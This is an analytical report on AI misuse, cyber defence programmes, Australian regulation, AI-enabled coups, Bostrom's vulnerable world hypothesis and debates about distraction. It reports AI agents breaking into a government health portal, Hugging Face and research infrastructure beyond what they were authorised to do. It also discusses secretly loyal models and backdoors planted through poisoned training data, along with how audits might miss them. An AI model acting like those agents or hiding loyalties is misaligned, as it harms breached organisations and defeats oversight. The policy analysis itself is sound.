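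Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Glasswing's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies, as well as dates that did not match when findings had appeared there. It still considered AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

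Anthropic later admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, with a focus on power, water, health care and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company promised to move its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software. This is the right correction, because repairs had fallen far behind the discovery of flaws.

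OpenAI gives defenders access through its Daybreak programme. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) describes a Blue level of access for general defence and a Red level for authorised security research with more advanced models. Since August, OpenAI has also supplied models to security firms, which build them into products their customers already use (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)). Its government users include NATO's communications agency, Ukraine's digital ministry and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

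OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports some results that outsiders can check. The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes are available for all four. Poland's cyber response team found six flaws in MikroTik router software and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. ENISA and a partner agency also reviewed 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws this review found and confirmed 95%. These reports were much more accurate than the poor ones that had overwhelmed some maintainers in the spring.

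OpenAI and Trail of Bits also run Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects find flaws and write patches for them. On 25 October its public dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 projects. People had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466. At least three-quarters of the findings had no accepted patch, though some may turn out to be minor or mistaken. After a project accepts a patch, its users still have to install it.

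They have reason to hesitate. Trail of Bits checked more than 130 of the accepted changes and found that they had introduced 21 new faults, most of which affected how the software worked. The company, which was assessing its own work, said none broke a security protection. A bank with a test laboratory can catch such faults before they cause problems, but a rural hospital may discover one only when its appointment system fails.

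### Who still lacks protection

Glasswing began with large technology companies, and a small hospital benefits from their work only after it installs the patches. OpenAI has tried to reach such organisations directly. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, it committed $1 billion in subsidised model access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States and prioritising essential services such as water and electricity. OpenAI aims to have this access used within six months, but a water company with no security staff also needs someone to run the model, test the patches and continue this work afterwards.

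Early access also helps the people who write patches more than the people who install them. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have one as good, which is roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models. Software maintainers can spend those months finding and fixing flaws in private. But once they publish a patch, attackers can study it with whatever tools they have, and users such as hospitals must install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Early access still helps the hospitals a little if attackers' weaker models take longer to turn the patch into an attack.

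Organizations that are slow to install security fixes are often better off having someone else do it. A hospital that rents software from a company that runs it centrally gets fixes without installing them, and Cloudflare's filters protected websites in a similar way. The drawback is dependence on a few large companies, whose failures would affect thousands of customers at once.

Raieste and colleagues also recommend that governments decide in advance which services must not fail. Estonia, which suffered the first cyberattack on a national scale in 2007, aims to keep such incidents from being decisive but does not expect to stop them all. A hospital that has practised working on paper can keep treating patients while its computers are down, whether because of an attack or a faulty software update.

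### OpenAI's blueprint and what governments have done

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals for governments published on 21 October, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. This is more optimistic than Toner's similar idea of an adaptation buffer, which only gives defenders time to prepare.

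The company wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI to the public, and users. It also wants more investment in fixing decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Its other proposals are to strengthen public institutions and give defenders advanced AI.

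OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, because it sells the models it wants defenders to use. Duties on hosting services would also fall on companies that run its competitors' open-weight models. OpenAI is also partly responding to a problem it caused, since it cites the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving its agents as reasons for stricter industry standards.

Much of the advice is sound anyway, and people outside the company had already given it. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable of serious attacks were only months from wide availability. They mainly recommended patching faster and controlling who can log in to what, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. Murray agreed, but was more insistent that organisations should fix the basics before buying AI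 to defend themselves.

The American government had already taken some of these steps. In an executive order signed on 2 June, it set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and patching of flaws. It also asked developers to give it up to 30 days of voluntary access to the most capable cyber models before release, and encouraged defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

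Patching advice is of limited use to institutions such as small utilities if they can't get help when they need it, and the agency that would normally help them is shrinking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which also proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million.

In December 2026 the administration announced that it was working with AI and cloud companies to harden critical infrastructure. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, issued a joint statement of support. The statement concerned post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Stronger encryption is worth having, but it wouldn't have fixed the PHP flaws. The move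 might help indirectly if it makes organisations list their old systems before replacing the encryption.

### Australia's recommendations

Australia has gone further towards binding rules after an accident in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government's investigation found that no confidential patient data had been compromised.

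On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted all of them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, highlights a requirement to report, within set deadlines, dangerous AI behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The review also recommended considering legal protection for people who report incidents or near misses. Ministers kept the full review private, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders can't compare the recommendations with the evidence behind them.

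One recommendation suggests a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence fits the portal break-in well, but it is less clear how it would apply when a criminal directs the model, or when someone has modified an open-weight model after its release. Several recommendations are only for agencies to consider or explore an option, so accepting them commits the government to less than it might seem.

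The same day, the government announced that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. The announcement did not include draft legislation, a starting date or a threshold for which models the rules would cover.

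A parliamentary committee has since proposed in its final report that regulators should not be able to penalise a company using information it was legally required to disclose, although they could still investigate independently (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). This would remove one reason to hide an incident, which matters more if the government also creates a criminal offence. The committee's proposals are not yet law.

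### What developers can do themselves

AI developers have three main safeguards against misuse of the models they keep on their own servers. One is to refuse dangerous requests and monitor conversations for misuse. This works best against beginners who depend on a company's chatbot, and less well against skilled attackers, who need less help and know how to make a request look ordinary. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, also pointed out that attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

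Strict refusals also block legitimate defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate its own break-in. Vetting customers can reduce that problem. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted users more capable and more permissive models for defensive work, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Identity checks keep out people who want to stay anonymous and make everyone else easier to trace. But they can't rule out a dishonest employee at an approved organisation or someone using a stolen account, so the company still has to monitor vetted customers.

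Protecting a model's weights means limiting which employees can access them, isolating the computers that store them from other networks, and watching for attempts to copy them. This protection matters most against states and well-funded criminals, who have the skill to steal a model and the computers to run it.

The Hugging Face incident gives some reason for concern about the theft of model weights. Before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, they had broken into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure by combining several weaknesses, including login credentials that had leaked online (Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026)). Nobody has reported that the agents took model weights, and they started from a position that an outside thief wouldn't have. Still, a foreign intelligence service could look for similar weaknesses. OpenAI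 has since used its own models to search its systems for ways to attack them, and people make the most important decisions about how to respond.

All three safeguards depend on the company controlling every copy of the model, so none of them applies to an open-weight model after its release. Partly for that reason, *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) recommends that governments invest in AI that detects and contains attacks, and in tested tools and public support for small utilities, schools and local governments. Someone also needs to install and maintain these defences.

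### Safeguards that outsiders cannot check

Since leading AI companies conceded in 2025 that their models might help with biological weapons, they can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. They have to argue that their safeguards work, which is harder for outsiders to verify.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum examined those safeguards and found them uneven and often inadequate, according to an automated summary posted by the EA Forum Team. The critic rated Anthropic's protections against misuse as the strongest and thought OpenAI had offered some supporting evidence. In the critic's view, Google DeepMind had disclosed little beyond its use of filters, and xAI's claims were vague and contradicted by examples.

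The post was harsher about how companies protect model weights. It used RAND's five-level scale and argued that current models warranted level 3, while OpenAI appeared to be at about level 2 and Google DeepMind was aiming for level 2. Resisting state-level attackers would probably require level 5. These ratings are one person's reading of what the companies had published. A company could be more secure than its documents suggest, but the public has no way to tell, which is much of the critic's point.

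Companies have a reason for some secrecy, because a full description of their defences would help people get past them. They have also invited some outside scrutiny. OpenAI announced in November that researchers from Cathedral would use its models to test its defences, and its October proposals supported independent assessments and government testing before release. A tester that OpenAI chooses can find weaknesses for it to fix, but the public learns little about how strong the defences are unless the tester can publish its conclusions without OpenAI's approval.

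The Australian committee proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. The evaluators could then inspect the safeguards without publishing details that would help an attacker. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants clear requirements for the skills evaluators must have, and asked the government where it would find such people.

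## Misuse by governments and by those who control AI

Evaluators with employee-like access could check whether a company's safeguards would stop a malicious customer, and whether anything would stop its chief executive or a minister with the power to give the company orders. Karnofsky named authoritarians before terrorists when he described misuse. The definition of misuse also covers harm that the law allows.

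Most defences against terrorists deny outsiders access, but governments and those who control AI already have it. A government can order a company to switch off a model's refusals, and it can exempt its own laboratories from DNA screening. A chief executive can have staff make a copy of the model that refuses no requests.

Karnofsky thought that even if AI never became transformative, better computer vision and audio recognition could dramatically change what surveillance is possible, and robotics could have major effects on war and policing.

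### How a few people could take over a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people at most kinds of work could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, sets out the argument in detail.

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of other people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep collecting taxes, and any of them can refuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the leaders of the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

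People who refuse to take part can stop a plot to misuse power, but AI could remove that obstacle by doing their work. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that everyone goes along is about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but a plot that needs fewer people is still harder to stop. A head of state could also replace soldiers and officials openly and present the change as a way to save money.

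A legislature might require military AI to obey the law rather than one commander, but hidden loyalties could defeat that rule. Someone senior at an AI company could have a system trained to pass every security test while remaining secretly loyal to him. Because companies use their current models to help build the next ones, that system might also make its successors loyal to him.

Tampering simpler than secret loyalty already works. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, with only 250 malicious documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. A secretly loyal model would need no trigger, because it would look for ways to help its master in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation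 to do this, but may soon have them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued an unauthorised plan for six days, so a lack of persistence may no longer be much of an obstacle.

Exclusive access could give a few people an advantage even without hidden loyalties or robot soldiers. If a company's leaders or a handful of officials have a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, they can run many copies of it in secret. They could gather power gradually and attempt a takeover only once nobody could resist.

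### Objections to the argument

Armies and tax offices still depend on people, so nobody could carry out this plan in full today. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, but an employee who uses AI to draft a memo has not been replaced by it. Davidson and his co-authors can reply that they are writing about more capable systems, and that rules are easier to make before anyone is powerful enough to ignore them. That is fair, but it is still a forecast that AI will replace human cooperation.

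A parliament, a rival company or a foreign government could use its own models to detect an AI-assisted coup plot and organise resistance. This would work if those models were about as good as the plotters', but not if only the plotters had access to the best models. The possibility of such resistance is therefore a better reason to spread access than to dismiss the danger.

Someone plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust it. If they replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems, few people would be left to monitor those systems, and one with goals of its own could take power for itself. That possibility might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead and risk an AI takeover as well as a coup. Better alignment would remove this deterrent by making the AI reliably do what its owner wants.

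Leaders can win an election and then use legal steps to weaken the courts, the press and the opposition, so they may not need a coup. None of these steps looks like a seizure of power, and a model trained to refuse illegal orders might help with all of them because each one is legal.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about this slower route in Wave 9 of its survey. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of these eight would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. The index has a hybrid category between democracy and authoritarian rule, so any of the eight would need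 a large drop in score to count as authoritarian.

It is unclear how much of that 25% is due to AI. Without any assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same, though an expert who expects no change could still see a sizeable chance of two more. Experts who predicted higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies without AI, so the forecast covers much more than the coups Davidson and his co-authors describe.

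### Checks that could be ready in advance

A check on powerful people has to come from someone they can't dismiss or quietly overrule. The measures in place in 2026 are weak by that standard.

Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives, and governments can write the same limit into contracts for police and military systems. The constitution Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 includes such a rule and applies it to requests from Anthropic itself. This is a useful precedent, but the company could train another version without the rule, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

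Independent auditors could look for such versions, and for hidden loyalties. They can test how a model behaves, examine its parameters for suspicious patterns, and check records of its training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these methods underdeveloped. An attacker can also design a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, one of which never appears in the company's tests. Australia plans to require independent evaluation of frontier developers, but a general safety evaluation might not look for secret loyalties.

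Banerjee and Aarne want American intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, and they want private firms to try to poison frontier models as a test. They also propose voluntary standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new government research programmes. These measures would help against a foreign spy or a rogue employee, but less against an American government that wanted a model loyal to it, since its own agencies would run much of the testing. Auditors who report to a legislature or a court would be a better check on the executive, provided the executive can't stop their work by calling it a security matter.

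Employees may notice a plot before any auditor does. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess those risks, and it defines catastrophe largely by mass deaths or damage of more than $1 billion. An engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive couldn't be sure that the law would protect them. Australia has so far agreed only to consider protecting people who report incidents.

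Legal limits on surveillance are more developed. The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring and most police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025. But the law exempts military and national security uses, and a government could cite that exemption to justify watching its opponents.

Governments and companies have done least to spread access to AI among bodies that could restrain one another. Anthropic and OpenAI have given restricted models to many companies and several allied governments, but chose these recipients for their role in cyber defense. A court or an opposition party that wanted to examine what a government was doing with AI would need a capable model, staff who could use it, and a supplier that the government couldn't order to cut off access.

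### When keeping AI from terrorists concentrates power

Efforts to stop terrorists from misusing AI usually aim to have fewer people control the most dangerous models. If they succeed, those few people have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. Publishing the weights would end that exclusive access, but it would also give terrorists the model.

This conflict is less severe than it looks, because there are many options between giving a powerful model to one owner and giving it to everyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that over some period each body holding such a model has a 20% chance of falling under the control of people who want to seize power and a 1% chance of letting the model leak. Suppose also that these risks are independent from one body to another.

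| Bodies holding the model | Plotters control all of them | At least one leaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 50 | Practically zero | About 40% |

The first few extra holders of a transformative AI system provide nearly all the protection against a monopoly, but each additional holder raises the risk of a leak. A society that feared both dangers would therefore want several holders, but not fifty, and certainly not a public release.

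The result depends heavily on whether the bodies are independent. Five companies in one country would not be, because the same government can pressure all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI complied when the American government wanted to limit who could use their models. The bodies holding the model would have to answer to different authorities, such as a legislature, a court and an allied country. They could reduce the risk of leaks by using the model on the developer's servers instead of holding copies, but the developer could then cut them off.

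Releasing model weights openly may also do less to counter concentrated power than its supporters hope. As long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, those who control the newest models keep their advantage. A state also has far more computers than a citizen who downloads a model, so it can run many more agents. Open models could still help journalists and opposition parties a great deal, especially where a government controls every company that might otherwise provide them with AI.

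### The strongest case for watching everyone

Bostrom's paper offers the strongest argument for accepting more central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have tried to ban physics or confiscate glass, but many cities would probably have burned anyway.

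His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. Devastation means at least that 15% of humanity dies, or that the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. The paper also covers wars and environmental damage, but the case for surveillance rests mainly on five premises about individuals and small groups:

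1. Technology will eventually let them devastate civilisation.
2. Some of them would do it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. Narrower defences would not stop them all.
4. Governments could stop them by watching everyone closely.
5. Such a system takes years to build, so it has to exist before the danger appears.

Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, saying only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Known dangers from AI misuse are well short of his threshold of 15% of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. That is nearly 500 times the 2.5 million killed by the central epidemic in Righetti's model. Future pathogens could be much worse, so Bostrom's caution is reasonable, but the mere possibility that the hypothesis is true is weak support for permanent surveillance.

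It is easier to accept that some people want mass destruction. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 worldwide. He argues that reducing their number would help surprisingly little. For a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could plausibly lie anywhere in a range spanning several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the number willing removes only 5% to 10% of the risk, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

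In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that this group's membership is not fixed. He thinks totalitarian rule creates a significant share of it, so surveillance meant to stop such people could produce more of them. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, but a novel is poor evidence for how often this happens. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the objection, because if halving the group barely lowers the risk of devastation, doubling it barely raises it. The objection is stronger for smaller attacks, since in Righetti's model doubling the number of people willing to start an epidemic doubles the expected deaths.

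The weakest premise in Bostrom's argument for surveillance is that narrower defences would fail. He is right that censorship only delays rediscovery, that nobody can restrict materials found everywhere, and that punishment doesn't deter someone willing to die. But a biological attacker needs more than common materials such as glass and a battery, and defences such as DNA screening and vaccines don't require watching everyone. Bostrom also says that a vulnerability closes once protective technology makes the damage acceptable. His argument therefore applies only to attacks that need no scarce ingredient and have no adequate defence.

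Another alternative, proposed by Ćirković, is to map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He compares the map to a mechanic's knowledge of which parts of a car are likely to fail, and would build it from expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models. He thinks sceptics should have to prove such a map impossible, and cites Orville Wright's claim that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Wright's mistake shows that experts can be too pessimistic, but not that anyone can draw this map. Such a map would also be useful to attackers.

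To show what effective surveillance could look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. It would probably catch many lone attackers but do little about governments. Bostrom concedes that stronger control at home could make wars between states more likely. The system would have to cover every country, since attackers could take refuge in any that refused, so he adds a global authority able to compel states to take part.

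Bostrom's argument supports using these powers only against acts that almost everyone condemns, but an officer could use them to watch someone planning a protest as well as someone growing a virus. The system he imagines relies partly on human officers, with other people overseeing them to prevent abuse. If AI also did the jobs of the officers and their overseers, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation, and the system built to stop terrorists would give him much of what a coup requires.

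Bostrom's best argument is that a dangerous discovery could spread within hours, and no government can build a reliable surveillance system that quickly. He suggests building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, while admitting that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use the system for oppression. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce that risk. He adds that a system designed carefully in advance might keep a government from building a more dangerous one in a panic.

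A standby surveillance system could be abused as soon as it exists, while the invention that would justify it may never come. Suppose the system prevented a 0.1% yearly chance of devastation but added a 0.5% yearly chance of lasting tyranny. Over 50 years, it would remove a risk of about 5% and create one of about 22%. These numbers are invented, and different ones would reverse the result. Nobody knows the real ones. Bostrom doesn't say whether surveillance is worth the danger overall. He suggests starting with partial measures such as tracking key biological equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and improving disease monitoring. His argument supports these measures much better than it supports watching everyone.

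### What helps against both

The table compares how well each measure restrains outsiders (such as terrorists and criminals) and insiders (governments and the people who run AI companies).

| Measure | Against outsiders | Against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and customer monitoring | Good while the model stays on the company's servers | Poor, and monitoring can expose critics |
| Mass surveillance | Probably good | Makes abuse easier |
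| Open release | Arms them | Some help to opponents |
| Security for weights and training data | Good | Good against spies and lone employees, poor against the leadership |
| Independent audits | Good at finding weak safeguards | Good if insiders can't choose or dismiss the auditors |
| Protection for employees who report abuse | Some help | Good |
| Masks, vaccines and software patches | Good | Good against foreign attacks, little use against repression |

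Audits and security do best across both columns, and they can support each other. For example, a company could require two people from different departments to approve any change to a model's training, and send an outside auditor a record that nobody can alter. This would stop a thief with one stolen password from changing the training, and a chief executive would again need accomplices to do it.

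Resilience is less effective against repression, but it has an advantage over surveillance even where both would work. Toner points out that state and local governments, start-ups and established companies can all contribute to it, so nobody has to run the whole effort. Stockpiling masks, for example, makes a hospital safer from a terrorist's virus without giving officials a new way to watch patients.

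## Whether attention to misuse crowds out AI's other consequences

A government that stockpiles masks against a terrorist's virus can't spend the same money on retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. Preparing for misuse can therefore crowd out work on AI's other consequences by taking attention, money or political effort away from it. Critics have mostly made this complaint about existential risk, the danger that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They say talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination in hiring.

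Attention to misuse can crowd out AI's other consequences in public concern, in the use of money and expert time, or on the policy agenda. Each needs its own evidence because each is limited in a different way. Someone who reads about bioterrorism can start to worry about it without worrying any less about discrimination. But a virologist who spends a day testing a chatbot can't spend that day inspecting a laboratory. A legislature can cover twenty subjects in one bill, though its members have time for only a few hearings a month. Voters might therefore care about discrimination as much as ever while their government's specialists all work on biological weapons.

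### What alarming headlines do to other worries

The best direct evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

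Depending on the experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing several possible outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. Reading about existential risk raised their rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, and in the first experiment it made them rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. Participants in the third experiment considered present harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

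One result, however, suggests a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for Hoes and Gilardi's many comparisons, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. A small distraction effect is still possible, but the experiments give little reason to expect a big one.

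Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. The rating scales let people give every risk a high score, which they couldn't do with a budget, so asking them to divide $100 among several risks would be a harder test. Hoes was suitably careful when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

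More importantly, the experiments did not test stories about misuse. The existential-risk narrative was about AI escaping human control, and the present harms included deepfake pornography, which is a form of misuse. Stories about misuse might distract people from other worries more than stories about extinction do, because people can easily picture a hacker shutting down their local hospital.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this more plausible. The researchers tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers attribute this partly to people's difficulty in engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Some of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, but the result was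 unwelcome to many of their allies, who have spent years warning about extinction.

Some people who fear extinction go further than Hoes and Gilardi and argue that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. Someone who learns one reason to distrust a technology may be more willing to believe another. The first experiment fits this idea, but the third provides weaker support. Combining worries can also be riskier in politics than in a survey, because an opponent who hears five reasons for regulating AI can attack the weakest and ignore the rest. Adding a far-fetched story about bioweapons to a campaign against discrimination could therefore damage the campaign.

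Public concern may have little influence on policy. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that political elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues to which the public gives low priority. Those institutions could neglect a harm that most people still worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

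### Where the money and the experts go

Some organisations working on AI's present harms raised more money after warnings about extinction became prominent in the spring of 2023, following the release of GPT-4. If the warnings had drawn money away from present harms, these organisations should have found it harder to raise funds. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. Ford's support for another such group, the Distributed AI Research Institute, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years they would spend it.

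These grants are good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding. They are weaker evidence about slower changes, since a foundation can take months to approve a grant, and nobody knows what Ford would have given if the warnings had never appeared. Ford had also decided to work on present harms before then. Crowding out is more likely inside an organisation that pays for several kinds of work from one budget, such as a government AI institute or a company's safety department. There are few good public figures on how those organisations divide their money.

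Funding work on one AI risk doesn't have to take money from work on another. A tiny fraction of private investment in generative AI would pay for a great deal of work on both misuse and discrimination. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from January 2025, identifies the assumption that such work competes for funds as one of several gaps in the distraction argument.

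*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the distraction argument into premises and examines whether each cause has its supposed effect. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction brought hype and investment to AI, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if the talk did attract investors, that would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. Some distraction could still occur, according to the paper, if people speak only about abstract future systems and openly play down AI's present harms. Warnings about misuse are less open to this charge when they concern attacks that have already happened.

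Expert time is harder to expand than a budget, because training another virologist takes years. Work on misuse is therefore most likely to crowd out other work that the same people could do. A microbiologist who tests chatbots could be making laboratories safer instead, and a security engineer who protects model weights could be repairing a hospital's computers. Their work on misuse is unlikely to displace research on AI and wages, which neither would have done. Officials and policy staff can switch subjects more easily, so their choice of subject probably matters more.

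### Places on the agenda

Some agendas have room for only a few topics. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing AI's wider effects on society. Shortly before the summit, the American government issued an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the screening of synthetic DNA. An order can be made longer, so adding one risk doesn't require removing another, but the officials who carry it out still have to decide what to do first.

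The order helped change the mind of at least one supporter of the distraction argument. Arvind Narayanan, who rejects most fears about AI turning against its makers, has publicly said that he was wrong about the argument. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since the order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

A single event can also quickly make misuse a top policy priority. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model pushed AI's cyber risks to the top of the American AI policy agenda. It is harder to tell which other issues, if any, became lower priorities as a result.

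The risks that developers have to examine are easier to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats covered by 12 developers' safety frameworks. The table sorts these threats by type and adds the eight risk chapters of the *International AI Safety Report*.

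| Document | Misuse | Loss of control and malfunctions | AI that speeds up AI research | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, risks that developers must always assess | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 developers' frameworks together | 23 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Misuse accounts for three of the four risks in the code and about two-thirds of the 35 threats in the frameworks. None of the frameworks lists job losses. Some of these classifications are debatable, because a model could manipulate people without anyone telling it to, and the code's CBRN category, as defined in *AI Act Documents*, includes "attacks or accidents".

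The number of headings is also a crude measure of effort. A company can put all malicious use under one heading, as xAI does, or split it into several. Developers wrote these frameworks for severe risks, so other departments may handle privacy and discrimination. The list is from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Companies may also give misuse more attention in their frameworks than in practice. CSET cites a report which found that fewer than half of the firms it reviewed described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

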